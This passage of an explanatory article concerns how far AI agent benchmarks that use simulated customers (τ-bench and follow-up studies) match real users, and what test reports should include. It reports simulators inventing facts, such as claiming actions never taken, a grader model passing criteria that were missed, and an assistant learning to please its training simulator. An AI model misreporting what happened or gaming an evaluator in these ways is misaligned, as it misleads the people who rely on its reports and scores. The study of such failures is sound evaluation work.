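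In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, Mei prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. According to the instruction, Mei is also in debt, sad and very brief.

A program scores the conversation as

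$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent told the customer everything required. Here the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The designers rewrote each instruction until it allowed only one correct outcome, which is why a program can do the scoring. It can still pass an agent that broke the policy, for instance by making the return without asking Mei to confirm it.

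The original test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues measured consistency as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single retail attempts in 2024, but its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts was only about 25%. The simulated customer words its messages differently each time, so some of that inconsistency may come from the simulator.

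### Does the simulator follow its instructions?

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) scored the simulated customer separately from the agent, using 375 tasks from a later version of τ-bench that adds telecoms and banking. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven other models took turns as the customer. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's instructions into four to eight pass-or-fail criteria, which a second model checked. Opus then graded the conversations.

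Their User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the customer meets every criterion:

$$\text{UFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{c_{ij}\text{ passes}\}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is criterion $j$ in conversation $i$, $m$ is the number of criteria that apply, and $N$ is the number of conversations. The score is strict. With an average of 5.7 criteria per task, a customer that met each criterion 97% of the time would score only about 0.84 if its failures were independent.

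| Model playing the customer | Conversations without a violation | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 31B | 84.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 26B | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 61.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.9% | 64.4% |

The same agent's success varied by 15.2 points depending on which model simulated the user. Qwen and GPT-5.4 mini broke their instructions about equally often, but the agent did 13.5 points better with Qwen. How much a violation affects the agent depends heavily on the kind of violation.

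Leaking information was by far the most common kind. Qwen opened one telecoms conversation with the customer's name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. The agent's success was only 4 points lower on average when leaks occurred, which makes sense because it would have asked for the phone number anyway. But in successful conversations with leaks, the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it passed a slightly different test. In a medical case, a leak could decide the result, for example if the man with indigestion mentioned the stairs without being asked.

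Some simulated customers invented facts. One played by Gemma 26B said it was turning off airplane mode but never operated its simulated phone. In another conversation, Gemma 26B's customer said a picture message had gone through, although the last check had shown a failure.

The violations that did the most damage to the agent's success rate were departures from the customer's goal, such as stopping early or accepting an outcome that the instructions ruled out. These were much rarer than leaks (134 failures against 480), but the agent's success rate was 52 points lower when they occurred. The ordinary score therefore counts some of the customer's mistakes as the agent's and does not reflect most of the leaks. The customer committed at least one violation in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

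The true share may be higher. In the telecoms tasks, Jain and Sandhu could check mechanically whether the simulated customer had carried out the required steps on its phone. The customer had missed a step in 54 conversations, and Opus had marked every criterion as passed in 23 of those. Opus had also written the grading criteria itself, and only one of the researchers audited a small sample of its work.

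A single score also hides what a simulator is bad at. Without the criteria about leaks, Qwen would rise from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B would drop from fourth to last.

### Does it behave like people?

A simulator that follows its instructions perfectly may still behave unlike a real customer. The test designers chose the rule that customers should wait to be asked, but some real customers give their name straight away.

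Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference by having 451 people play the customer in τ-bench. Three people did each of the 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and 31 simulators did the same tasks. The researchers combined six comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

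The first four components cover communication style, how the customer gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. For a measure with value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. ECE is a calibration error that compares the agent's success with simulators to its success with people. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

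| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** |

The scores for people measure how well separate groups of people agreed with one another, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling. Communication style accounts for about 42% of the gap between that ceiling and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1. Some of the style features measured, such as the use of dashes, probably have little effect on whether an agent can do its job.

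A high index also does not guarantee realistic results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of the 31 simulators, as low as the error between groups of people, but its index was 60.3, the fourth lowest. Newer models did not reliably score higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

#### Earlier information, fewer complaints, kinder ratings

Simulators tended to give more information early than people did. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two messages, while people used 32%. In a task about returning an air purifier, the person gave only a name and a postcode when asked for identification. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns, compared with the person's eight.

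Simulators also complained less. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking in an airline task, the person repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised, then asked for three bags on a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip. The evidence on reactions to errors is fairly rough because it comes from keyword counts across all messages, with no check for whether an error had just occurred.

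After each conversation, both people and simulators rated the agent. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and by 18% of the scale for overall score. It was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode". It succeeded less often with all four models trained to imitate users or to sound human than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, which is plausible because these models also had low index scores.

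The real gap may be wider. The researchers used an automated check to remove conversations in which people played their role badly or answered the survey carelessly. Ordinary customers aren't screened this way, and they may be less patient than people paid to act out a task.

Simulators can also push back too often. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had simulators write the next user message in real chats where an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users pushed back in 20.5% of cases after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back in 27.1% of cases whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user. After challenges, it disputed 49% of the assistant's positions that were judged wrong and 21% of those judged correct, while real users disputed 24% and 19%. Such a simulator helps the assistant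 by correcting mistakes that most real users would let pass. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude simulators responded to challenges and endorsements much more like real users, so testers need to check each simulator separately.

People who role-play are also an imperfect standard. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated shoppers with real purchase records and finds that the distortion is concentrated among the people who didn't buy.

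#### Asking the simulator to be more human

To reduce these differences, Zhou, Sun and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal facts gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back.

| | People | Standard prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
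| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The revised prompt improved politeness and the timing of information but made the simulator worse overall. The test covered one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt may exist. Still, a tester can't assume that telling a simulator to act more like a real person will make it do so.

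### Does it give the same results as people?

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. Averaged over three runs, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 8.9-point range is probably too large to be chance, but the researchers acknowledge that the tasks may have been in Sonnet 4.5's training data.

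To compare simulators with people, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose 18 tasks: three that had succeeded in none of the five runs, three that had succeeded in one, and so on up to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did four tasks each with the same agent. The researchers adapted expected calibration error, a measure of whether predicted probabilities come true:

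$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\bigl|\,s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}\,\bigr|$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's success rate on difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. For American participants, the error was 15.1 points. The two worst levels were

$$|30.8 - 0| = 30.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad |39.0 - 60| = 21.0,$$

an average of 25.9. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three simulated runs out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. If the six levels had about equal weight, the other four were off by an average of just under 10 points.

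Regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be less extreme on a second try, probably explains part of the first gap. The researchers sorted the tasks by the simulated results and then used those same results in the comparison. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the bottom level could probably succeed sometimes, even with simulated customers. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and ran it again, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, though the new instruction may have caused some of those changes.

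The second gap is harder to explain by regression to the mean. The average success rate on all the retail tasks was about 68%, so tasks that scored 60% should, if anything, score slightly higher on a second try. The drop to 39.0% looks more like a real difference between people and simulators, although it is based on three tasks.

A fairer comparison would use one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks and a fresh set to compare with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues partly avoided the problem by sorting tasks by their average result across all simulators. Even so, when they compared different groups of people with one another, the calibration error was about 8 points. An error of 15.1 should therefore be compared with a figure like that rather than with zero, though the two studies are too different for an exact comparison.

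#### Differences by dialect

A simulator can match one group of people and misrepresent another. Seshadri and colleagues compared White Americans who mostly speak Standard American English with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
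| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The difference between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among older participants, but only 22 participants over 55 spoke African American Vernacular English. Since the groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't show that the wording of their messages caused the difference. Differences between young adults in the four countries were small enough to be due to chance.

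The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was 50% by design, and the rate for speakers of Standard American English was 50.6%. These averages were close because overestimates on some tasks cancelled underestimates on others, so the simulator's calibration error for these speakers was still 11.7. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the same simulator overestimated success by more than 10 points. Simulated results alone would not have shown that the agent served these speakers worse.

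Making simulated customers less polite reduced the calibration error for this group by 4.9 points but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenyans raised it by 8.6 points.

#### Who caused the failure?

Even when an agent succeeds equally often with simulated users and with people, its failures may call for different repairs. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with people, where the person's own misunderstandings or omissions caused 62.2%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might concentrate on the agent's mistakes with its tools, when people needed more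 help explaining what they wanted. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) measures this difference by checking whether the same party is to blame when a conversation with a person and one with a simulator both fail.

### The case for simulators

A simulator can give inaccurate success rates and still rank assistants usefully, especially if it has information about the people it imitates. Dou and colleagues tested this with their 909 real conversations about mathematics problems and document writing. They gave GPT-4o a profile of each participant, including what the person knew, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. GPT-4o then talked to the assistants as that person, and a separate GPT-4o rater scored the assistants.

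The rank correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. When the rater read real conversations instead of simulated ones, the correlation was 0.83 for mathematics and 0.89 for documents. Imperfect simulation therefore reduced agreement slightly in mathematics and considerably more in document writing. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with more than 5 dollars for a real one.

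These correlations somewhat overstate how well the simulator would work in practice. Dou and colleagues took each profile from the conversation they wanted to reproduce, so the simulator already had information about how that person had behaved. A tester with a new assistant and new users would have only older profiles. The correlations also cover 27 groups, made by splitting nine assistants' results by difficulty or document type. In document writing, people rated the assistants about equally except for two weak ones, which a simulator can easily place last.

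#### Do better simulators produce better assistants?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged simulators by how useful they were for training assistants. They trained copies of one small assistant, each in conversation with a different simulator. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model, trained further on real users' messages. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

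| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with human-data simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with human-data simulator vs trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People saw no clear benefit from training with the role-player. However, that training had raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the role-player was also the user in the test. The assistant trained on the human-data simulator scored 88.7 in the same test, so a tester using only the role-player would have judged the two trained assistants equal. When the human-data simulator was the user, the assistant trained with the role-player scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5, which agrees with people's preference. Testing an assistant with a simulator that its developers did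 not use in training is an easy way to detect this problem.

The human-data simulator's advantage may not extend to other tasks. The people in this study did only writing tasks, and the assistants were small. UserLM, which also learned from real users' messages, scored just 62.0 on the User-Sim Index in customer service.

#### Looking human and ranking correctly

Research on search engines shows that a more realistic simulated user does not always rank systems more accurately. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested four simple simulators of people clicking on search results. On one set of real sessions, the simulator that was easiest to tell from real users ranked ten search systems almost perfectly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.96. Another simulator, which chose results by position and ignored their content, was slightly harder to tell from real users, but its ranking was no better than chance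 (−0.07). Across 48 combinations of simulator and data, how human a simulator looked to a trained classifier had almost no correlation with the quality of its ranking (0.09). However, the ten systems were artificial, and the simulators were click models rather than language models.

Similar systems are harder to rank with a simulated user. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked twelve conversational search systems, and its ranking had a tau of 0.66 against one by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Among the six most similar systems, tau was 0.33 on the 2023 data and 0.87 on the 2024 data.

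### Can the checks detect a bad simulator?

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the checks used on simulated users by deliberately adding ten faults to simulators that worked with agents on software and documents. The faults included approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal and favouring one agent. The measures adapted from SimulatorArena detected six of the ten faults, and the behavioural index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. None of the four existing sets of measures detected the simulator that favoured one agent, although its bias changed the agents' ranking.

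The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had designed them with these faults in mind. A fault counted as detected if the average score on any one of many measures fell reliably, which is much easier than spotting a single bad conversation. Cutting conversations short was a fault, but it improved the realism score for length because the normal simulator talked for longer than real users. None of the six simulators they compared was best at all three of ranking agents, matching overall behaviour and preserving individual users' goals.

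### What a test report should include

A report on an assistant tested with simulated users should give readers enough to judge the simulator as well.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The simulator's model, version, full prompt and disclosure rules | Changing only the model moved an agent's success by 9 points in one study and 15 in another |
| Results with several simulators, including one the developers did not use in training | An assistant may have learned to please one simulator |
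| Leaks, inventions and early endings, counted separately for passes and failures | Leaks can hide in passes, and early endings can cause failures |
| Who caused each failure, in a sample of conversations | The assistant may be losing marks for the simulator's mistakes |
| Behaviour, task results and ratings as separate figures | A combined index can hide a serious weakness |
| Difficulty levels based on separate runs | Reusing the same runs exaggerates the gap between simulators and people |
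| Results with people, split by user group | An average can hide a group that the assistant serves badly |

The last row needs real participants, but not for every case. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Evaluators should report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same.

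To estimate a success rate near 50% to within 5 points either way, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

conversations with people. At the prices that Dou and colleagues paid, this would cost roughly 2,000 to 2,500 dollars. The formula treats conversations as independent, so a tester who gives each person several tasks, or reuses a small set of cases, will need more. Estimating the rate equally well for each of several user groups would take about 384 conversations per group.
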